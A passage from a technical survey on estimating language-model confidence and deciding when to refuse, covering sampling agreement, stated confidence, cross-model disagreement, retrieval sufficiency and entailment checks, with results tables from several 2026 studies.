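Agreement was 0.006 worse than stated confidence on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution, so it had the better Brier score despite its worse ECE. Always forecasting 28%, the models' overall accuracy, would have given a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that by 0.031, and agreement by 0.056.

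Some of this resolution probably comes from the calibration step. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the signals separately for each combination, so even a useless signal would get lower confidence on harder question sets. This is the main reason the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 before calibration to 0.83 after. But all three signals had the same advantage, so it doesn't explain agreement's lead over the other two.

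The five hypotheses did badly:

- **Stated confidence is stable across prompt formats.** The data falsified this. The researchers required correlations of at least 0.60 between three formats. They found 0.13 between a 0–100 score and the five labels, 0.25 between the labels and a choice to answer or pass, and −0.07 between the score and that choice.
- **Agreement is the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst.** The data falsified this too. On the full test sets, the three ECEs lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate.
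- **Conflicts between the signals follow from features of the question.** The pattern did not repeat across combinations.
- **Instruction training changes how stated confidence relates to the other signals.** The researchers could not test this because the untuned 7B model used practically only two of the five labels.
- **Probes become informative at earlier layers for recalling facts than for reasoning.** This received partial support. In a follow-up analysis, probes passed the required level about 7% of the way through the network for facts and 28% for reasoning. In nine of eleven factual cases, though, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well.

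Stated confidence on the 0–100 scale can be uninformative. About 87% of the scores were 90 or higher. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned 0, so answering was worthwhile when confidence was above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that agreement among repeated answers is the most informative single signal they measured, though it takes about ten times as much compute as answering once. The evidence covers only ten of their 30 combinations.

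### How many answers are enough?

The agreement rate estimates the probability $s$ that the model gives a particular answer. With $n$ attempts, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For $s = 0.7$, this is 0.32 with two answers, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. Halving the error requires four times as many answers, which takes a lot of compute for reasoning models because they write a long chain of thought before each one.

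Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured the benefit on three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) and 17 mostly multiple-choice tasks. They also had the models state a confidence with each answer, averaged it over the answers that matched the majority, and tested the mean of this figure and the agreement rate. The table gives AUROC:

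| Signal | Answers | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Mean of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Mean of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

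Going from two answers to five improved the performance of agreement at least about twice as much as going from five to eight, except in mathematics, where the later gain was relatively larger. Stated confidence still did better than agreement on all three averages, the reverse of what Ghosh and colleagues found. With eight answers, agreement did better on only four of the 17 tasks: physics, engineering, law and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

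Reasoning may explain part of the reversal. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort with equal token budgets, agreement was much weaker at high effort, while stated confidence remained strong.

Combining agreement with stated confidence works better with two answers than either signal alone does with eight. This is probably partly because two answers either match or don't, so agreement takes only two values and leaves most questions tied. Stated confidence can order the questions within each tie.

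A system can also sample more answers for some questions than for others. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used about 20 answers per question instead of 50, and the majority answer was no less accurate.

### Learning agreement from pairs of answers

The Binary Agreement method of Zollo and colleagues does the extra sampling before deployment. The deployed system generates one answer, and a small fitted model predicts how often further attempts would agree with it. The developer doesn't need labelled questions or many answers per question.

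For each preparation question, the model generates one answer to be judged and a second answer as a test. Let $B$ be 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. One such result says little about one question, but its expected value is the true agreement rate $S$ of the first answer. For any score $U$ computed from the question and the first answer, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U].$$

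Averaging $B$ over many questions with similar scores therefore estimates their average agreement rate. The method uses this fact to train a logistic regression that predicts $B$ from the model's internal activations. It uses the fact again, on separate questions, to fit a non-decreasing step function that turns the regression's output into a calibrated agreement rate. A developer can also skip the regression and apply the step function directly to token probabilities.

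Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters on two mathematics and three question-answering datasets, 36 combinations in all. They used 400 questions per dataset for preparation and 600 for testing.

| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Binary Agreement, token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
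| Binary Agreement, two answers per training question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Binary Agreement, five answers per training question | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Agreement among 100 answers when deployed | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same method with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Binary Agreement reduced the calibration error to less than half that of token probability but improved the ranking much less. At every refusal rate tested, from 5% to 90%, it raised the accuracy of the remaining answers more than token probability or stated confidence did. However, sampling 100 answers separated right from wrong far better, which is a good reason to keep using repeated sampling where it is practical. The token-probability version had a low calibration error but no better ranking than before, as expected from a step function.

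The 100-answer result also seems to conflict with the finding that stated confidence beats agreement, but the comparisons differ in several ways. Zollo and colleagues compared 100 answers with a single stated confidence on free-text questions, where unrelated guesses seldom coincide. Del and colleagues used at most eight answers and mostly multiple-choice questions, where wrong guesses often match by chance.

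Binary Agreement has a formal guarantee, but only for predicting agreement. With enough preparation questions, the calibration error with respect to $S$ approaches zero. For correctness $Z$ and confidence $C$, a second error remains:

$$|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C| \;\le\; |\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C| + |\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]|.$$

The last term is the gap between how often the model agrees with itself and how often it is right. More preparation questions cannot shrink that gap. The method's average ECE was 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on question answering. On question answering, even agreement among 100 answers had an ECE of 0.144.

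### When the model repeats the same mistake

Tan and colleagues studied the case in which this gap is widest. They call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers, plus the answer the model gives when it always takes the most likely token, all have the same wrong meaning. They then measured how well several signals separate such errors from right answers, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations:

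| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own true-or-false verdict | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The collapse of semantic entropy almost follows from its definition, because an error repeated 16 times has the lowest possible dispersion and correct answers can at best tie with it. The drop in the other signals is more informative because it means they miss some of the same errors, so adding them to semantic entropy only partly fixes the problem. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as models got larger, while other errors fell sharply.

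Taking a majority vote over more samples can make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The majority of 11 answers is then wrong with probability 0.75, and the majority of 101 with probability 0.98.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from such fixed preferences. For each question, they estimated the model's preferences from some of its runs and simulated independent draws from them. In five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement in wrong majorities. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 answers came from a different sampling set-up, so the difference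 may not be due to the models. In both cases, drawing more samples would mostly give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

Ding found that a model's repeated answers to hard questions often agree on a wrong answer. In his data, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. When participants prompted it to reason step by step, the majority answer was wrong in 28% of the cases with at least 80% agreement.

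Some of this agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer across orders for only 35% of them. The benchmark may also contribute to the confident errors. Ding notes that some GPQA questions look ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, and a correct, consistent answer to such a question would count as a confident error.

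A smaller test with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions found a similar pattern in newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher. The test had too few questions to rank the two models reliably, but high agreement did not guarantee a right answer in either.

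### Does reasoning make errors more consistent?

Comparisons between models cannot settle this, because reasoning models also differ from others in training and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided the problem by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off while their weights stay the same. He drew eight answers per question and measured the chance that two wrong answers to a question coincide. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give wrong answer $a$, the chance is

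$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Six wrong answers in groups of 4, 1 and 1 give $C = 12/30 = 0.4$, where $C$ is the chance that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, match. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 32B model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. When Althoubi kept only questions on which both modes made at least two errors, $C$ still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data, so the increase was not just a side effect of reasoning models making errors on different, harder questions.

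Reasoning also reduced the share of questions with fewer than half the answers right, from 37% to 14% on average. A refusal system built on a reasoning model therefore has fewer mistakes to catch, but checking agreement is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

### What other models add

A second model can expose a repeated mistake if it makes different mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a score. Let $s$ be the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 to 1. The model's own uncertainty is one minus the average similarity among its own answers, and the total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models:

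$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \overline{s}_{\text{own}}, \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \overline{s}_{\text{cross}}, \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}.$$

If a model always answers "1912" and the other models give unrelated years, $U_{\text{own}}$ is 0 but $U_{\text{total}}$ is close to 1. If every model always answers "1912", both are 0, even if that year is wrong.

The researchers gave both methods ten answers, either all from one model or two from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty had the higher AUROC on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

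The effect of cross-model comparison on refusals depended on how many questions the system still had to answer. AURC fell on every task, for example from 0.304 to 0.206 on HotpotQA. But at 80% coverage, selective accuracy improved by only 0.7 percentage points on average, and it got worse on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The large AURC gains must therefore come mostly from lower coverage, where the system answers only when it is most confident, so cross-model comparison suits systems that can refuse often.

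Disagreement works best as a signal when a question has one correct answer. When Hamidieh and colleagues looked at summarisation, the models wrote different but valid summaries, which raised the uncertainty score without indicating an error. The score also penalises a model that is right when the others are wrong.

How much a second model helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Two published estimates of this overlap have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also consistent errors of Llama-3.1-70B. That is a share of all Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model got right. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. That figure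 excludes questions that only one of the models got wrong.

Ding also looked at shared failures separately. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the same 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. Both figures can be true because a second model exposes many errors by answering correctly, but when it is also wrong, it often repeats the first model's mistake.

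Disagreement among models can still support a useful refusal rule in a narrow task. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin built a system that combined seven model outputs to check quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith, and refused to judge a quotation when the outputs disagreed too much. On the development set, refusing 44% of the quotations gave 94% accuracy on the rest. Such a rule cannot catch an error that all the models share. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same six of the 46 questions, although a faulty answer key may explain some of these misses.

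## What does retrieved evidence add to a model's confidence?

A document can expose a mistake that asking the same model again, or asking other models, would miss because they give the same wrong answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages, and the language model answers with those passages in its prompt. A refusal system can then check the answer against the passages.

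"Supported by the evidence" can refer to four different measurements. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. Passage 1 names the director as Bong Joon-ho, passage 2 gives his birth year as 1969, and passage 3 mentions an award the film won in 2019.

| Measurement | What it compares | In the example |
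|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The question and each passage | All three passages are on topic |
| Sufficiency | The question and the whole set of passages | 1 and 2 are enough to answer; 1 and 3 are not |
| Entailment | The answer and the passages | 1 and 2 entail "1969" |
| Contradiction | The answer and the passages | 1 and 2 contradict "1970"; 1 and 3 do not |

A system can measure relevance and sufficiency before the model answers, but it can check entailment and contradiction only once there is an answer. Low entailment can mean either that the passages contradict the answer or that they don't settle the question. *SURE-RAG* (2026) therefore sorts answers into supported, refuted and insufficient, and treats only supported answers as safe to give.

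### Relevance scores

Retrievers already score every passage, so using these scores takes no extra computation. BM25, a classic formula, counts the words that the question and passage share and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever turns the question and passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures their similarity. A cross-encoder is slower because it reads the question and passage together, so systems often use it only to rerank the best candidates.

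The simplest refusal rule sets a minimum for the top retrieval score. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested how well that score predicts whether the retriever has found at least one relevant document. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose searches require logical reasoning, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.61 across the retrievers tested. A passage can match the topic closely but fail to meet a condition in the question. The gap between the top score and a lower-ranked one, such as the 25th, worked better because a relevant passage tends to score well above the rest.

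The researchers then gave the top five passages to Qwen3.6-27B and kept the answers with the highest retrieval confidence. The table gives selective accuracy, averaged over 11 retrievers:

| Signal | 10% coverage | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 65.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| Score gap | 74.1% | 71.0% | 68.8% | 63.5% |

The top score hardly helps at all. The gap is useful, but refusing half of the questions still gains only about five points.

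Relevance scores also transfer poorly between datasets. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) compared ways of detecting questions that the passages cannot answer. On SQuAD, a question-answering model trained on that dataset reached an AUROC of 0.86, while a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, a set of web searches, reached 0.63. On MS MARCO, the cross-encoder reached 0.83 and the question-answering model 0.70. In code search, *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) found that a threshold on the top score did not improve results on naturally occurring queries with no relevant file. One retriever refused 94.0% of these queries, but it accepted only 37.7% of the queries that had a relevant file.

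Using the scores to discard weak passages has mixed results too. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* that this raised the share of consistent answers from 53.0% to 59.5% on a set of expert questions. On a financial dataset, where the retriever often missed the right source, it lowered the share from 65.3% to 49.7%.

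### Do the passages contain an answer?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", a passage placing Ali in Paris is insufficient because it could mean Paris, Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

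Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a model can apply it to new questions. Joren and colleagues call such a model an autorater. They labeled 115 difficult examples by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93.0% of the labels after seeing one worked example. FLAMe, a cheaper 24-billion-parameter model, matched 87.8%. An entailment model that also received the correct answer matched 82.6%. It missed more of the sufficient cases, partly because a passage can support a plausible answer other than the official one.

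A test of whether a passage contains enough evidence to answer a question can easily be too easy if the unanswerable questions are unrelated to the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, Chen and colleagues found that counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same passage.

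The source of the labels also affects how useful a signal appears. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) first used existing human relevance judgements, which are incomplete, to label retrieved passages as sufficient or insufficient. With one retriever, the top relevance score had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best model that read the passages. When a language model judged sufficiency instead, the AUROC of the models that read the passages rose significantly with every retriever. A developer who uses incomplete labels may therefore discard a useful signal.

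### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. A system can check each part separately:

1. Split the answer into claims, usually with a language model, so that each can be true or false independently.
2. For each claim $i$ and passage $j$, have an entailment model estimate the probability $e_{ij}$ that the passage entails the claim and the probability $d_{ij}$ that it contradicts it.
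3. Keep the highest value of each across the passages:

$$E_i = \max_j e_{ij}, \qquad D_i = \max_j d_{ij}.$$

4. Count the share of the $m$ claims whose best entailment reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{claim coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[E_i \ge \theta].$$

Claim coverage is the proportion of claims that the context supports. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes the faithfulness score in RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit, in the same way. Claim coverage is separate from a refusal system's coverage of questions.

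Suppose a model writes four claims about the Eiffel Tower, and the passages cover its opening, its builder and its height. The scores here are invented:

| Claim | Best entailment | Highest contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| It is 250 metres tall | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Painters last repainted it in spring | 0.04 | 0.03 |

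With $\theta = 0.5$, claim coverage is 50%. The two unsupported claims have similar entailment scores, so a system that uses only entailment would miss that the passages contradict the height but contain nothing about the painting. With separate scores for each claim, a system could delete these two and give the rest of the answer, whereas a single score would force it to accept or refuse the whole answer.

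Using only the best passage fails when a claim depends on several. For example, neither passage 1 nor passage 2 alone entails that the director of *Parasite* was born in 1969. Joining the passages before checking entailment avoids this problem, if the entailment model can handle the combined length.

The scores also need calibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. Joren and colleagues took the highest entailment probability across sections of the context and found that a threshold of 0.05 worked best. They chose that threshold on the same 115 examples they used for testing, so the entailment model's 82.6% accuracy is probably a little too high.

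### A wrong answer with perfect support

Suppose someone asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, and the only retrieved passage gives the date as July 1968. The model answers "July 1968". The passage gets the best possible score on all four measurements, because it is relevant and sufficient, it entails the answer, and nothing contradicts it. But the answer is a year too early, since Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

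Adding a correct passage that gives July 1969 leaves the best entailment score for the wrong answer unchanged and raises the contradiction score. The system can now detect a conflict, but to decide which passage is correct it also needs the model's own knowledge or information about the sources. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) accordingly treats faithfulness to the passages and truth as separate properties. It also matches each claim to the tokens that express it, so a system can compute the model's own probability for the claim.

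*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) created cases like the Apollo example by replacing the correct answer in a good passage with a plausible wrong one. Telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading. *NOVA* (2026) found that models given both correct and false passages tend to settle on one answer and state about as much confidence as they do without the false passages.

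### Does a sufficiency label improve refusals?

The clearest test of two signals together comes from Joren and colleagues, who compared a model's confidence in its own answers with that same confidence plus a label for whether the retrieved context was sufficient to answer the question. For Gemma 2 27B, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge five times whether the answer was correct. That many calls would have been expensive for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so they asked each model for its two most likely answers, with probabilities, and used the more probable one.

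The researchers divided the passages into sections of 1,600 tokens and labelled the context sufficient if FLAMe accepted any section, so the label can miss evidence spread across sections. They then used logistic regression to combine the confidence and the yes-or-no label into one score, and applied a threshold to that score to choose which questions to answer.

Joren and colleagues plot selective accuracy with and without the label across the full range of coverage, and give figures for these cases:

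| Model | Dataset | Coverage | Gain from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | HotpotQA | Where accuracy is highest | Over 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HotpotQA | About 70% | Over 5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | MuSiQue | All levels | None |

In the last case, the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma correctly answered only 18.4% of MuSiQue's questions, which each require two to four facts. Elsewhere, the combined score generally matched or beat confidence alone.

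The accuracy of the models with and without sufficient context shows why the label works better as one input than as a rule:

| Model | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.5% | 49.4% | 83.4% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 59.5% | 83.4% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64.1% | 37.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% |

Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers. These come from the model's memory, lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and passages that supply one fact the model lacked. Models also often answer incorrectly when the context is sufficient, because they can misread the relevant passages or combine them badly.

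A large accuracy gap doesn't guarantee a large gain in selective accuracy. Gemini's gap is wider on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, yet Joren and colleagues single out its gain on HotpotQA. The label helps only to the extent that the model's confidence doesn't already reflect it. The gains are evidence that retrieval support can improve discrimination, but they don't show whether the combined scores are calibrated.

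### Later work on sufficiency

Chen and colleagues confirmed that models are poor at refusing on their own. They told twelve open models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and they refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

Their alternative, RINSE, adds three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the whole set as sufficient. They tested it on pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence built from the same example. RINSE ranked the sufficient evidence higher in 83.7% of pairs on average, though no single signal worked on every dataset. A frontier model using the prompt from Joren and colleagues scored 78.4%, and a local model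 with 1.5 billion parameters, asked directly, scored 54.0%.

On NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news, methods that relied on a generated answer scored between 50.3% and 52.0%, close to chance, while RINSE scored 77.3%. The model can't have memorised invented news, so this dataset isolates the effect of the evidence well. In ordinary use, a model can answer correctly from memory even when the evidence is insufficient, and these cases can't be identified from a better sufficiency score.

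Other judges make different errors. On HotpotQA, the one in *S2G-RAG* (2026) wrongly accepted 6.44% of insufficient contexts but rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones, which would cause many needless refusals if the system stopped there. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* points out that the passages may answer only part of a question, so a single label for the whole question is too coarse.

### Why two of AB-RAG's three signals did badly

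Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, tested retrieval signals separately before trusting them together. AB-RAG answers from five passages and retrieves five more if its confidence is below 0.6, for at most three rounds. Its confidence is

$$\text{Conf} = 0.7\,S_1 + 0.05\,S_2 + 0.25\,S_3.$$

- **Model certainty ($S_1$)** is the average token probability for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Llama-3.2-3B and Claude Haiku, it is the share of three sampled answers that agree.
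- **Evidence agreement ($S_2$)** is the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the passages.
- **Retrieval variance ($S_3$)** measures how widely the reranker's relevance scores are spread.

The table gives the AUROC for each signal and for the combined score:

| Model and dataset | Model certainty | Evidence agreement | Retrieval variance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
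| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 | 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 | 0.733 |

Model certainty was the only strong predictor, and only for Claude. The combined score ranked answers worse than certainty alone in all four settings, which the paper doesn't mention. Adding weak signals with hand-picked weights apparently made the ranking worse.

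Kamthan attributes the failure of evidence agreement to a difference in length. The answers are a few words long and the passages about a hundred, so the similarity reflects that difference more than whether the passage supports the answer. Length alone would explain a score near 0.5, but Claude's scores were well below that. The grading method may explain the rest. Kamthan counted an answer as right only if it matched the official one exactly, so "Wichita, Kansas" was wrong when the official answer was "Wichita". Longer answers probably resemble the passages more and also fail this test more often. An entailment check, which Kamthan suggests for future work, would be a fairer test of evidence agreement.

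Kamthan first gave retrieval variance a negative sign, assuming that widely spread scores meant an uncertain retriever. This gave an AUROC of 0.427 on Claude's HotpotQA answers. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so a positive sign gave 0.573. The positive sign makes sense because a wide spread can mean that the reranker has separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones, much like Holdcroft and colleagues' score gap. However, the signal was still worse than chance for Qwen. With 200 questions and about a third of them answered correctly, the standard error is roughly 0.04, so even 0.573 could be chance.

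The paper's main result is that Claude got 57.6% of its 139 high-confidence TriviaQA answers right and none of the 61 low-confidence ones. With the published weights, retrieval cannot affect that split, which depends only on whether all three answers to a question match. Three matching answers contribute 0.7 to the confidence, which is already above the threshold of 0.6. Two matching answers contribute 0.47, and the retrieval signals can add at most 0.11, so the total stays below the threshold.

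Kamthan ran the study on one laptop, searching a few thousand passages, so its exact figures are less useful than its method of testing each signal alone. Model certainty is also not always a strong signal when retrieval is involved. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) found that the model's own likelihood was a weak signal in every form it measured.

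### How passages change the model's own confidence

Retrieved passages also affect the signals that come from the model itself. An early study of this, by Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, inserted passages into multiple-choice medical questions. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by a calibration error similar to ECE, both in percent. The passages came between the question and the options:

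| Model | No passage | Supporting passage | Three unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 51.5 / 5.6 | 88.5 / 7.6 | 39.4 / 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.2 / 12.1 | 89.1 / 7.0 | 40.8 / 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.5 / 4.0 | 93.2 / 8.8 | 44.7 / 18.7 |

Ozaki and colleagues write that supporting passages improved calibration for Phi and Qwen, but their figures show this only for Qwen2.5-14B. The direction of the calibration error matters more for a refusal system. From the reported probabilities, Qwen2.5-72B's average confidence was about 84% with the supporting passage, below its accuracy of 93%. With unrelated passages it was about 64%, well above its accuracy of 45%. A single temperature cannot correct both errors because it would have to raise confidence in the first case and lower it in the second. The calibration step therefore needs some information about passage quality.

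Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, ran a more detailed test with short factual questions. They chose unhelpful passages that resembled the question, which makes them harder to dismiss than random text. The table gives the Brier score for agreement among 16 sampled answers, leaving out refusals:

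| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B, English | Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One supporting, nine unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Five supporting, five unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| One supporting, nineteen unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 |

One supporting passage made a large difference, even among nineteen unhelpful ones. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as extremely well calibrated in this condition, but part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. If the reported accuracies cover the same answers, Murphy's formula gives the Brier score for always forecasting Qwen's overall accuracy as about 0.24 with no passages, 0.14 with ten unhelpful ones and 0.12 with one supporting passage. Compared with this constant forecast, agreement was slightly worse without passages, much worse with unhelpful ones and clearly better with a supporting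 one. Its raw score rose only from 0.250 without passages to 0.261 with unhelpful ones, which understates the harm they did.

### How passages change refusals

Qwen refused 2.7% of the questions when given no passages, 36.3% when given ten unhelpful passages, and none when given one supporting passage. The accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 41.1% with no passages to 16.8% with the ten unhelpful ones. The reported rates imply that, with the unhelpful passages, Qwen refused about 36% of the questions it could answer unaided and 37% of those it could not, so its refusals were almost unrelated to what it knew.

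Joren and colleagues found the opposite effect in larger models. Retrieval reduced refusals from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results are compatible because the refusal rates before retrieval and the passages differed. Gemini's 100% refusal rate was on FreshQA, where answers change over time, so refusing without documents was sensible. The passages there were sufficient for 77.4% of questions, so the model should have answered many of the questions it stopped refusing. Retrieval may still make a model more willing to answer even when the passages don't help.

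Training a model to refuse did not reliably solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. When they then gave it ten unhelpful passages, it refused 67.8% of the questions it could answer unaided, up from 35.5%. They reduced this to 27.0% by including unhelpful passages in the training prompts and teaching the model to answer from memory when it could. The training method with the best refusals often did not have the best calibration.

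A more promising method measures the model's uncertainty both with and without the passages. Zhou and colleagues judge whether the model knows the answer from its uncertainty without passages and how much that uncertainty changes when passages are added. They apply a refusal threshold only if the model appears not to know. With ten unhelpful passages, the untrained Qwen refused 77.0% of the questions it could answer unaided under an ordinary threshold, and 28.2% under the two-step method. The share of questions handled correctly, by a right answer or a justified refusal, rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. The method requires generating answers twice. This test used only unhelpful passages, so the gain may be smaller when the retriever usually finds the right document.

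## When does a verifier's judgement improve the decision to answer?

A verifier can also test an answer without looking anything up, for example by redoing a calculation or looking for a faulty step, and return a score or a verdict of pass or fail. This helps only if the verifier catches mistakes that the answering model missed, which is more likely when the two are independent. From most to least independent, the main types are:

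- **Code or a calculator.** A calculator's result for 17% of 2,340 doesn't depend on what the language model answered. But the model usually chooses what to compute. If it treats a 20% discount followed by a 10% discount as 30% off, a calculator will confirm that $100 becomes $70, when the right answer is $72. Unit tests check programs in a similar way, though a pass is not separate evidence if the same tests also define which programs count as right.
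- **A separately trained checker.** Developers train a reward model on labelled solutions to score new ones. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, and a process reward model scores each step.
- **Another language model.** A prompt is enough to turn a second model into a judge, but that model has probably learned from much of the same text.
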